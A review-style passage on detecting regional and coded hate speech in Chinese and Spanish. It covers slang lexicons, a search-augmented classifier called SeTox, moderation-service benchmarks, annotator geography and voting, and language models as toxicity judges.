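| Lexicon only | 71.2 | 41.7 |
| Labelled examples only | 68.7 | 58.3 |
| Lexicon, then labelled examples | 70.6 | 60.0 |

Adding the lexicon to the labelled examples raised F1 by just under two points on both datasets. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is due to chance. It also describes the combined training as the best on both datasets, but training on the lexicon alone gave a higher F1 on COLD. The lexicon-only model found 88% of the offensive texts, but only 60% of the texts it flagged were offensive. Its accuracy fell to 66%, from 70% without any training. A model trained only on hateful terms seems to flag too much text as hateful, much like a blocklist.

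Some larger models can already identify much of this slang. When Bai and colleagues tested six of them on picking out hateful terms in the comments, DeepSeek-v3 found 79% of the listed slang, counting partial matches, and GPT-4o found 42%. In a comparison of 100 explanations, GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated DeepSeek-v3's above a human's 73% of the time. GPT-4o may be biased toward the way language models write, but the result suggests that a glossary would help DeepSeek-v3 less than it would help a weaker model. Spellings based on sound, including regional pronunciation, still lower detection by most models.

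Researchers continue to combine lexicons with trained models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penetrating Linguistic Disguises*, build a lexicon into a model that marks the hateful parts of STATE ToxiCN comments. Wei, Li and colleagues, in *Cracking the Code*, gave language models general information about six types of coded hate speech instead of individual lexicon entries, and found that this helped the models detect implicit hate in both Chinese and English.

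### Where people use the words

Neither lexicon has a field for where people use a term. Bai and colleagues discuss a slur for gay men that comes from Cantonese, but an entry has no field to record whether it is still mainly southern or now common across China. Lu and colleagues describe Hatebase, one of their starting lists, as organised by region, but they sorted their own terms only by target. According to Hatebase's *What other hate speech data sources are available?*, the project officially ended in 2022, so it no longer provides current regional information.

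ToxiCN records each comment's platform, topic and labels, but not the writer's province. The province can't be inferred from the platform, because Zhihu and Tieba have users all over the country, or from the script, because 99.7% of the text is in Simplified characters. COLD and CDial-Bias also come from large national sites. A researcher can use ToxiCN to compare Zhihu with Tieba, where the abuse is more direct, but not to compare provinces such as Sichuan and Shandong.

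These gaps can carry over into later work. *AEGIS* (2026) uses STATE ToxiCN and its lexicon as Mandarin data, and Cui and colleagues drew on the two datasets for some of the candidates for their list of new insults. On the *ToxiCN Family* project page, updated in May 2026, Lu warns that the data reflect the users and moderation policies of the sites they came from, and that models trained on them shouldn't make moderation decisions alone.

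TKE could use regional information if a lexicon included it. A term used mainly in Sichuan could get a "Sichuan" vector in addition to its group vector, and the classifier could combine this with the writer's location. Like the country tags in the Latin American competition, this approach would need labelled examples from each place.

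## Chinese words that became insults: looking up meanings on the web

Lexicons go out of date because people keep giving ordinary words new meanings. 安卓 is the Chinese name for Android, the phone software, but some people also use it for anyone they consider low-grade. Cui and colleagues collected 974 terms with hidden meanings like this and trained a small language model, SeTox, to look up unfamiliar words on Google before classifying a message. SeTox found 92.9% of the toxic sentences in their test. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found almost as many without searching, and most of SeTox's improvement over the untrained model didn't depend on searching either.

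### From phone brand to insult

A neologism can be a new word or an old word with a new sense. *Hatevolution* (2025), which tests language models on evolving hate speech, gives the English example of "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel.

The insulting sense of 安卓 ("Android") owes much to Hu Chenfeng, a livestreamer who made videos about the cost of living. According to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025), Hu used "Apple" as an adjective for good things, as in Apple cars and Apple universities, and "Android" for poor ones. He also applied the words to people, and Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes his "Android people" as lower-middle-class consumers struggling to get by. Once the word stood for a kind of person, anyone could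 use it as an insult, as in the lexicon's example sentence, "I don't want to talk to an Android person like you".

田园女 ("country girl") looks like a plain description of a woman from a village, but it is short for 田园女权 ("country feminism"), with the last character of 女权 ("feminism") left out. 田园 (*tiányuán*) means "rural" or "rustic", but Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, explains that in arguments about gender it became a derogatory word for stubborn, militant feminists. Critics contrast "Chinese country feminism" with a supposedly purer Western kind. Another Sixth Tone article traces the phrase to the mongrel dogs and cats of the Chinese countryside.

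### Building the lexicon

Cui and colleagues took candidate terms from Chinese slang sites, from ToxiCN and its follow-up, and from Weibo comments on topics that often start arguments, such as gender and food safety. They instructed a small language model to pick out suspicious words in the comments, even when it was unclear whether the words were harmful.

The researchers then searched Google for each candidate term and gave the top nine results to Qwen3-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model labeled the term as normal or as one of five kinds of risk. If the first page of results showed a toxic meaning, they treated that meaning as a public consensus.

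| Kind of risk | Example | Literal meaning | Hidden meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory attack | 安卓 | Android | low-grade person |
| Sensitive topic | 落榜艺术生 | failed art student | Adolf Hitler |
| Immoral behaviour | 劈腿 | to split one's legs | to cheat on a partner |
| Adult content | 为爱鼓掌 | to clap for love | to have sex |
| Illegal activity | 开盒 | to open the box | to expose someone's private details |

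Qwen3-Max also wrote each entry, which included the old meaning, the new one, an explanation of the change and an example sentence. Four people, drawn from the paper's authors and their colleagues, then reviewed the entries in two rounds. In the first, each person corrected mistakes in one batch and brought disputed terms to the group. In the second, they swapped batches and checked one another's work.

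"Toxic" is a broad label here, and can apply to a sentence about a cheating husband or one about politics. The instructions for labelling sensitive topics give the example 河蟹 ("river crab"), a pun on "harmony" that people use for censorship. In another sentence, "calcium tablets" was a pun on "gay films". SeTox identified the pun but labelled the sentence safe, which the researchers counted as an error because distributing such films is illegal in China. A platform in Taiwan might well label the sentence safe too.

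### How SeTox works

SeTox is built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. It first checks each sentence for terms that are unclear or seem to have an unusual meaning. If it finds one, it writes a Google search query for that term and receives the results. It then labels the sentence safe or unsafe and gives a reason.

Cui and colleagues trained it on 1,595 examples:

- 484 toxic sentences using terms from the lexicon
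- 511 harmless sentences using new expressions such as YYDS ("forever the best")
- 300 openly toxic sentences and 300 harmless ones without new expressions

The first two groups came with a search query, its results and an explanation that Qwen3-Max wrote from those results. The last group had no searches, so the model could also learn when not to look anything up.

One test sentence contained 春山学 ("spring mountain studies"), a term that came from a televised gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme at the group's expense. Qwen2.5-7B has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so the untrained model gave an incorrect definition and misclassified the sentence. SeTox looked up the term and flagged the sentence.

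### The scores

The main test had 490 toxic sentences and 134 harmless ones, all containing new expressions. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published detection rates and overall accuracy, and some are approximate because of rounding.

| System | Toxic sentences found (of 490) | Detection rate | Harmless sentences passed (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation | 0 | 0% | 134 |
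| Perspective | 29 | 5.9% | 132 |
| Tencent moderation | 81 | 16.5% | 128 |
| Aliyun, comment service | 104 | 21.2% | 126 |
| Aliyun, user-content service | 129 | 26.3% | 130 |
| GPT-4o | about 274 | 55.8% | about 134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | about 304 | 62.1% | about 134 |
| Qwen3-Max | about 421 | 85.8% | about 134 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 450 | 91.8% | 130 |
| SeTox | 455 | 92.9% | 132 |

Baidu's zero isn't evidence about new words, because the service also flagged nothing in a second test of 368 sentences without them, 164 of which were openly toxic. It may have been running with settings that don't cover this kind of abuse. The other services did lose accuracy on new senses. Their scores imply that Perspective found about 43% of the openly toxic sentences, Tencent 39%, and Aliyun's comment service 32%.

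Llama Guard 3, the Meta model that did badly on Taiwanese texts, correctly classified only 25% of the sentences with new expressions. A program that flagged nothing would have got 21%. ShieldLM, another specialised safety model, got 81%, but a program that flagged everything would have got 79%.

Every system in the table passed at least 126 of the 134 harmless sentences, so new expressions caused few false alarms. A word like 安卓 in its ordinary sense is a harder problem. Cui and colleagues show SeTox correctly passing one harmless sentence with 安卓, but they don't say how many of the 134 used a word that can also be an insult. If most used expressions like YYDS, which are nearly always friendly, the test gives little evidence of how SeTox would treat a forum for Android users.

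The number of harmless sentences is also small. SeTox wrongly flagged two of 134, a rate of 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Even 1.5% matters when abuse is rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages were toxic, SeTox would find about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 148 others, so only 39% of the messages it flagged would be toxic.

### How much did searching help?

The researchers also trained a version of SeTox without the search tool.

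| Version | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B, no search | 62.1% |
| Trained, no search | 87.6% |
| Trained, with search | 92.9% |

Training alone accounts for about 26 of the 31 points gained, and search adds the other five. Cui and colleagues suggest that the version without search still learned from explanations based on search results. That may have taught it to flag odd uses of harmless words in general, since the test used a different half of the lexicon from the training data.

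The trained model could also have learned how the toxic sentences are typically worded. Qwen3-Max wrote those sentences for both training and testing, following the same instructions. Only the listed term was supposed to make each sentence toxic, but the other words often show the hostility too. "I don't want to talk to an Android person like you" is hostile whatever "Android" means. Before the test, the researchers asked the untrained model to explain each term. It flagged 52% of the toxic sentences whose terms it couldn't explain, so it must have used other clues or guessed.

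Searching improved the explanations more. 深井冰 (literally "deep well ice") sounds like 神经病 ("mentally ill") and is used to mock people who behave strangely. The version without search flagged a sentence containing the term but wrongly explained it as an insult for someone emotionally detached. A moderator who relied on that explanation could easily misjudge an appeal.

The comparison with other language models gives SeTox an advantage. A term entered the lexicon only if Google's first page showed a toxic meaning, and SeTox could search Google during the test while the other models could not. The test left out toxic meanings that Google didn't show, so SeTox lost no points on words where searching doesn't help. Giving Gemini the same search results would have shown whether SeTox's training added anything.

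SeTox found only five more toxic sentences than Gemini. It found six more among those whose terms the untrained model couldn't explain, which is where searching should help, and one fewer among the rest. But a difference of five in 490 could easily be chance, since SeTox's own total of correct answers varied by about seven across three runs. SeTox's small size is a clearer advantage, because a platform can run a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

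### Newer models and words without a sentence

More recent models also have trouble when they see only the word. In *CIBuzzBench*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each of 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords was harmful. GPT-5.5 drafted the labels, and graduate students checked them. A term counted as harmful only if people commonly use it to attack a person, group or identity, so a euphemism for sex wouldn't qualify.

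With English instructions, F1 for harmful terms ranged from 49 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores aren't comparable with the 96 that SeTox scored for toxic sentences in Cui and colleagues' own test, because only 14% of the buzzwords were harmful, compared with 79% of the sentences. Flagging everything would score 25 on the buzzwords and 88 on the sentences.

When classifying terms as harmful or harmless, the models made the most mistakes on sound-based puns and figurative expressions. The term "4000+" is a coded curse that wishes death on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained it correctly when asked what it meant, but classified it as harmless when asked whether it was harmful. Looking up the term wouldn't have fixed that error, because the model could already give the correct meaning.

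### Whose consensus?

Search results can't replace a survey of speakers. Kilgarriff's *Googleology is Bad Science* (2007) warns that search engines rank pages by a complex, unknown algorithm, so researchers can't tell what biases it introduces. *Google as a Research Tool* (2011) adds that results depend on the searcher's location and search history. Cui and colleagues chose Google for its coverage and fresh results, but don't report where they searched from. Google is blocked in mainland China, so many of the people whose language they studied wouldn't see those results.

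Some groups also write more of the web pages than others. Gan's *Patriarchy, Networked Misogyny, and Interpreting Feminism in China* found that participants in male-dominated discussions on Zhihu divide feminists into authentic and fake. They call *tianyuan* feminists fake and accuse them of wanting rights without responsibilities.

The example definition of 田园女 that Cui and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max repeats much of this accusation. It describes the targets as fake feminists who seek privileges for women and avoid obligations. It also includes a warning that people use the label to silence women, so it does convey the word's hostility. But it presents the attackers' description of these women as the word's meaning, and a feminist would probably define the word differently.

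People can agree that a word is an insult without agreeing on what it means. In *What Is "Rural Feminism"?*, Yang, Guo and Arteel (2023) collected 2,104 Zhihu texts about the phrase, which they call a stigmatising buzzword. *Anatomy of a buzzword* reports that people use a close variant, "Chinese pastoral feminism", to criticise others and never themselves, but that it has no generally accepted definition. Agreement that a phrase is hostile may be enough to decide whether to flag a message, but an explanation based on one group's definition could still mislead a moderator.

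Censorship also changes the search results. In September 2025 China's internet regulator began a campaign against content it considered divisive or pessimistic, and platforms removed Hu's posts and videos. The regulator later accused him of stirring up conflict with claims such as "Android users are lower class", according to China Daily. The Communist Party committee of Zhejiang province objected on its blog to his use of "Android", partly because Chinese phone brands use that software. A search for the insult now will probably return more about the scandal than posts by people using the word. The news coverage makes this insult's meaning easy to look up, but there is no such coverage for insults that never cause a national scandal.

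### A sense known in one city

Local meanings are likely to be missing from the first page. Suppose a share *s* of the pages containing a word use or explain its local insulting sense, and Google's nine results are a random selection of those pages. The chance that at least one shows the insult is:

1 − (1 − *s*)⁹

| Share of pages with the local sense | Chance that it appears in nine results |
|---|---|
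| 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 9% |

Real search results aren't random. A slang dictionary near the top could reveal a rare sense, while a word with a common commercial meaning could return a page of shops. A search for 機車 from Taipei might return nine pages about scooters. The word would then look harmless, and Qwen3-Max would leave it out of the lexicon.

Cui and colleagues include the insult, in its Simplified spelling 机车, among their examples of words with new meanings. They explain it as "fussy" or "picky" but don't mention Taiwan. Their entries record whether a sense came from an online community, the media, a public event or folk culture, but not where people use it. The four reviewers came from three provinces, so they may have had little besides the same search results to help them judge an insult from elsewhere.

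SeTox also has to identify which words need looking up. This is easier with 春山学, which looks strange, than with a common word such as 机车, which the model may interpret as "motorcycle". Even when it searches, it can choose the wrong characters. One sentence it missed contained 册那, a Shanghainese curse whose characters make no sense together in Mandarin, followed by 操作 ("operation"). SeTox searched for 那操作 ("that operation") instead. Its query contained the whole target term in 91% of cases and matched it exactly in 75%.

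Adding a place to the query, such as "机车 Taiwan", might bring up the local sense, though the software would need to know where the message came from. The software could also collect posts by people who use the word. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 31 Weibo and Xiaohongshu posts for each of 1,127 buzzwords, removed any that explained the word, and asked models to work out a definition. GPT-4o's definitions scored 2.05 out of 5 for accuracy without posts, and 3.04 with posts and the paper's own prompting method.

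If those posts came with the writers' locations, a researcher could write separate definitions for Shanghai and Chengdu. But a score of 3.04 is still low, and the models did much worse on buzzwords that weren't in their training data, which would probably include many local insults. Someone from each city would still need to check the definitions.

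## Annotators from different countries

A majority label can be wrong when most of the annotators don't know a local insult. The obvious remedy is to hire annotators from the country where the insult is used, and Spanish datasets have drawn on some countries far more than others. There is less evidence that diverse annotators produce a better detector than there is for this imbalance. Experiments on English data suggest that keeping every annotator's labels isn't enough to improve a detector.

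### A slur that only Chileans know

Chileans make up about 4% of the world's Spanish speakers. Suppose only they know a certain slur, and a research team draws three annotators at random from all Spanish speakers. The chance that none of the three is Chilean is 0.96³, or 88.5%, so the chance that at least one knows the word is 11.5%. A majority label of "toxic" needs at least two Chileans:

3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ = 0.0047

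That is about 0.5%, or one message in 214.

Adding more random annotators makes the majority label worse. With five, the chance of including at least one Chilean rises to 18.5%, but the chance of including the three needed for a majority falls to 0.06%. The team would need 17 annotators for an even chance of including a Chilean, and the other 16 would probably outvote that person.

Majority voting is still the usual way to settle disagreements between annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators and eight that settled disagreements in meetings. Some teams keep only the messages on which everyone agrees. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists three Indonesian datasets whose creators did this.

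The table shows what would happen to 1,000 abusive messages containing the Chilean slur under each method, assuming that every Chilean recognises the abuse and nobody else does.

| Method | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three random annotators | 5 | 995 | 0 |
| Unanimous labels only, three random annotators | 0 | 885 | 115 |
| Toxic if any of three random annotators says so | 115 | 885 | 0 |
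| Majority of three Chileans | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Here, discarding disputed messages removes nearly every message that a Chilean marked as toxic. Labeling a message toxic on a single vote keeps those messages but causes false alarms elsewhere. If three annotators each independently mark 5% of harmless messages as toxic, 0.7% of harmless messages will get at least two toxic votes and 14.3% will get at least one.

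A team can also keep every label and record the annotator's country. In the example, the 3,000 labels would include about 120 from Chileans, all "toxic", and 2,880 from other people, all "harmless". Anyone who compared the countries would notice the difference. But a slur that appeared in only 25 messages would get about three Chilean labels, too few to distinguish a local slur from one person's mistake. The team would need a quota for each country, and three annotators from each of twenty countries would mean 60 labels per message.

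Sending each message to three people from the writer's country is much cheaper, but the team has to know where the writer lives. It also records only how people in that country interpret the message. For a forum that Uruguayans and Mexicans share, the team would need labels from both countries to record both interpretations of *pendejo*.

### Which countries the Spanish tweets came from

Tonneau and colleagues found seven Spanish hate speech datasets, which contained 48,861 texts in total. Six consisted of tweets, and the researchers obtained the tweet IDs for four of those, covering 24,752 tweets. They tried to identify each writer's country from the tweet's geotag, which records where someone posted it. If a tweet had no geotag, they ran the location in the writer's profile through Google's geocoding service, which converts place names into map coordinates.

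This gave a country for 13,273 tweets, or 54%. In a check of 50 Spanish profile locations that the service had matched to a country, 96% were correct. A team could therefore route only about half of these old tweets to local annotators, partly because people had deleted some of them. A platform would usually know more about its own users.

Most of the writers in the Spanish datasets came from Chile and Spain. Tonneau and colleagues compared each country's share of writers with its share of Facebook and Instagram users and its share of native speakers. Chile and Spain were over-represented on both measures, while Colombia, Venezuela and Peru were under-represented. Twitter's mix of users explains only part of this. Countries' shares of the datasets correlated with their shares of Twitter users at 0.43 for Spanish and 0.99 for English.

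One dataset can skew such a small collection. The Chilean dataset that labels profanity by intent has 9,834 tweets, or 20% of the texts in all seven Spanish datasets. That is about five times Chile's share of Spanish speakers. Its creators searched for Chilean terms, which is appropriate for a study of Chilean abuse. But a developer who pools the available Spanish data will get far more examples of Chilean insults than of Peruvian or Venezuelan ones.

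The location figures are also incomplete, and people in some countries may be more willing to put a real place in their profile. Still, missing locations alone are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

For 66% of the Spanish datasets, the creators reported where both the texts and the annotators came from, and the two origins matched at least partly. None of the English datasets came with both details. For one set of 80,000 English tweets, 48% of the annotators came from Venezuela. An annotator from Venezuela might not know either meaning of "Paki", which Tonneau and colleagues give as an example of a word that is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain.

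*Web(er) of Hate* reports that more than half of the datasets in the wider survey gave no information about their annotators' backgrounds, and only 18 gave a location such as nationality. As a result, nobody can separate the labels in most existing data by the annotators' country.

### The same sentences in 21 countries

Annotators can also disagree about a message even when they understand every word. *D3CODE* (2024) asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries, balanced by age and gender, whether English sentences were offensive. It grouped the countries into eight regions and found substantial differences between them, which partly reflected the annotators' individual moral values.

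Using the same sentences everywhere makes the comparison fair but leaves out regional vocabulary. The test can show whether a Mexican and an Argentine who both read English disagree about a sentence's politeness or morality, but not how they would react to *coger* or *concha*.

The regional groups are also too broad for comparisons within Spanish or Chinese. "Latin America" consists of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, so it includes Portuguese speakers and leaves out Chile. The "Sinosphere" consists of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, so its average can't represent Chinese speakers or show differences between the mainland, Taiwan and Singapore.

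*D3CODE* warns against treating countries as uniform, and agreement figures from other datasets support the warning. Tonneau and colleagues describe a collection of 11,000 Mexican tweets about LGBT people, labelled by eleven Mexicans and one Colombian. The annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.43, about the same as for the xenophobia tweets from Spain and Latin America. The annotators of a dataset of Portuguese tweets were all native speakers studying information science, and their kappa was 0.17. Sharing a language, and usually a country, didn't remove the disagreement, though vague instructions may have caused some of it.

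### Do varied labels improve a detector?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested whether a model could recover the information a majority vote discards. It used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones, and 42.6% of all disagreements were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive.

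The study compared three ways of training:

- on the majority label alone
- on "soft" labels, which keep the split between annotators (for example, two-thirds offensive and one-third hateful)
- with a separate output for each annotator, so that the model learns to predict individual people's labels

None of the models solved the problem at the boundary between hateful and offensive. The model with separate outputs performed best overall, but it correctly classified only 24.5% of the disputed offensive posts. The majority-label model was more confident in its mistakes at the boundary than the model with separate outputs, which could mislead an operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human.

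This result counts against the idea that storing every label will fix a detector, but recruiting annotators by country could still help. Three crowdworkers per post provide little evidence about how any one community uses a word, and a model can't learn how Chileans read a slur if no Chilean labelled it.

Another approach is to give the model information about the annotators. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested this on two datasets and found that it improved predictions in some conditions and acted as noise in others. It helped most when:

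- annotators mostly agreed on the training examples but often disagreed on the test examples
- the researchers measured ambiguity in fine detail
- there was enough training data
- the same kinds of people had labelled the training and test examples

The last two conditions are a problem for small countries. As with the country tags in the Latin American competition, the label "Uruguay" is of little use if no Uruguayans annotated the training data.

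Cai and Zafarani then built a model that first makes a prediction from the text alone and adjusts it for the annotator's background only where that seems useful. In outline:

final score = text score + *g* × background adjustment

Here *g* is a gate that the model can open or close for each example. It could open the gate for a message with *pendejo*, predicting different judgments from Mexicans and Uruguayans, and leave it nearly closed for a death threat in plain Spanish. The design worked well in the paper's tests, especially when annotators disagreed or the text-only prediction was uncertain.

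Neither study used Spanish or Chinese. A more direct test would be to have Chileans and Spaniards label the same Chilean tweets, then train one detector on each group's labels and test both on new tweets labelled by other Chileans. Local annotators labelled the Chilean and Argentine datasets, but no outsiders did so for comparison, so the results can't show how much the annotators' origin mattered.

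### Stricter rules for annotators

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions, and clearer ones can reduce it with the same annotators. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, replaced the single question "Is the tweet toxic or offensive?" with two. Annotators decided whether the text was aimed at other people, then rated its aggression as none, mild or intense. A tweet counted as toxic only if it was aimed at other people and at least mildly aggressive.

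Under these rules, a person who swears at their own bad luck isn't being toxic. The rules would also separate the Chilean stadium tweet from the referee tweet.

Two annotators without the rules agreed on 76.5% of 400 English tweets (kappa 0.52), compared with 92.5% for two annotators with the rules (kappa 0.75). The pairs were different people, though. The first was a marketing student and a linguistics student, while the second was two linguistics students whom Hou had trained. Some of the improvement may come from the second pair's similar backgrounds.

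Higher agreement also doesn't make labels correct, because annotators can apply a rule about swear words only to words they recognise as swearing.

Hou points out that no research establishes how diverse an annotation team should be or how many people it needs. The sampling example partly answers this for regional slurs. The number of annotators needed depends on what share of the pool knows the word, and random recruitment won't work when that share is small.

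### Language models as judges in 60 varieties

Language models could provide labels where local annotators are scarce, if their judgments match those of local people. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked five models to rate sentences in 60 language varieties from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). The Chinese varieties were Cantonese and standard Chinese in Simplified and Traditional characters, and Spanish wasn't included.

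The sentences came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated English statements that focuses on implicit hate speech. For Chinese, the researchers translated them with Meta's No Language Left Behind system and had a GPT model improve translations that seemed to lose meaning. For some other languages, they used programs that convert standard text into dialect. Because the Chinese sentences were translated from American material, they were unlikely to contain the insults that people use in Hong Kong or Taipei.

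Faisal and colleagues calculated three consistency scores. One compares each model's ratings with human ratings. Another compares its ratings of the same sentence across languages, and the last compares its ratings of a dialect with those of the related standard variety. All three have the same basic form:

consistency = 1 − (typical difference in rating / 4)

The largest possible difference is 4, and identical ratings score 100%. The final column gives the number of sentences for which the model returned a usable rating in every variety.

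| Model | With humans | Across languages | Across dialects | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.2% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 380 |
| Mistral NeMo | 68.6% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 380 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.1% | 85.2% | 83.2% | 13 |

Of the kinds of agreement measured, agreement with humans was the weakest for every model. GPT-4.1's ratings typically differed from human ratings by about 1.7 points, but its ratings of the same sentence in dialect and in the standard variety differed by only about 0.4. Gemma's scores are weak evidence because they are based on only 13 sentences.

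A model can be consistent across varieties without judging well. One that rated every sentence 3 would score 100% on both measures. In a small check, two annotators rated 100 of the English sentences. If all the human ratings were distributed like theirs, always answering 3 would score about 66% for agreement with humans, higher than four of the five models.

Dialect doesn't explain most of the disagreement with humans. On a related measure of similarity to the human ratings, GPT-4.1 scored 66.1 for standard English, 59.5 for standard Chinese in Simplified characters and 58.4 for Cantonese. Its ratings were already far from the human ones in English, and its score for Cantonese was only slightly lower than for standard Chinese.

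The human ratings also came from the English sentences. If a translation softened an insult, a model could rate the Chinese text correctly and still be marked wrong. GPT-4.1 rated 59% of the toxic English sentences lower in standard Chinese, but either the model or the translation could have caused this. The researchers checked one language, Bengali, with human annotators, and the average rating was almost the same as in English (2.46 against 2.51). The Chinese versions need a similar check, because the machine translations into Traditional characters were poor before the GPT model revised them.

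All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may agree with people more often. To find out whether a model can replace a Hong Kong annotator, researchers would need to compare it with people from Hong Kong on messages written there.

### Cost, harm and the limits of nationality

Collecting labels from every country is expensive. A set of 10,000 messages needs 30,000 labels with three annotators per message, but 600,000 with three from each of twenty countries. A team could avoid most of the extra labels by first asking local people about individual words, as in the audit of Perspective, and then collecting regional labels only for messages containing words whose meaning varies. If 5% of messages contained such a word and the rest got three labels each, the total would be 58,500, about twice the original 30,000.

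Local annotation can also expose a few people to a great deal of abuse, because the pool of Chilean annotators, for example, is much smaller than the general pool. If 1,000 abusive Chilean messages each need three labels, three annotators would each have to read all of them, while 30 would read 100 each. Teams can also limit working hours, let people skip messages and mix in harmless ones, which a detector needs in its training data anyway. These measures reduce the exposure but don't eliminate it, so a team should budget for the extra people from the start.

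Nationality is a crude guide to how someone speaks. A retired teacher in Santiago may know less teenage slang than a young Peruvian who plays online games with Chileans, and someone who grew up in Lima may have lived in Madrid for decades. Recording age, class and subculture would help, but would soon make the groups tiny. Twenty countries, three age bands and two genders make 120 groups, so 30,000 labels spread evenly would give only 250 per group. A short vocabulary test would be more practical. The team could find candidates by nationality, ask them to explain a dozen local expressions, and choose those who can.

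Testing annotators' vocabulary won't resolve disagreements about values. Two Mexicans may both know that *puto*, which football crowds chant, is a slur for a gay man, and still disagree about whether the chant is hateful. Asking annotators first what the word means in the message, and then whether the message is abusive, would separate misunderstanding from disagreement. The team could leave out the votes of people who didn't understand the word and keep all the votes of those who did, even where they disagree. If seven out of ten call the chant abusive, the platform still has to decide whether that is enough to remove it, even if it hires more annotators to measure the split more precisely.
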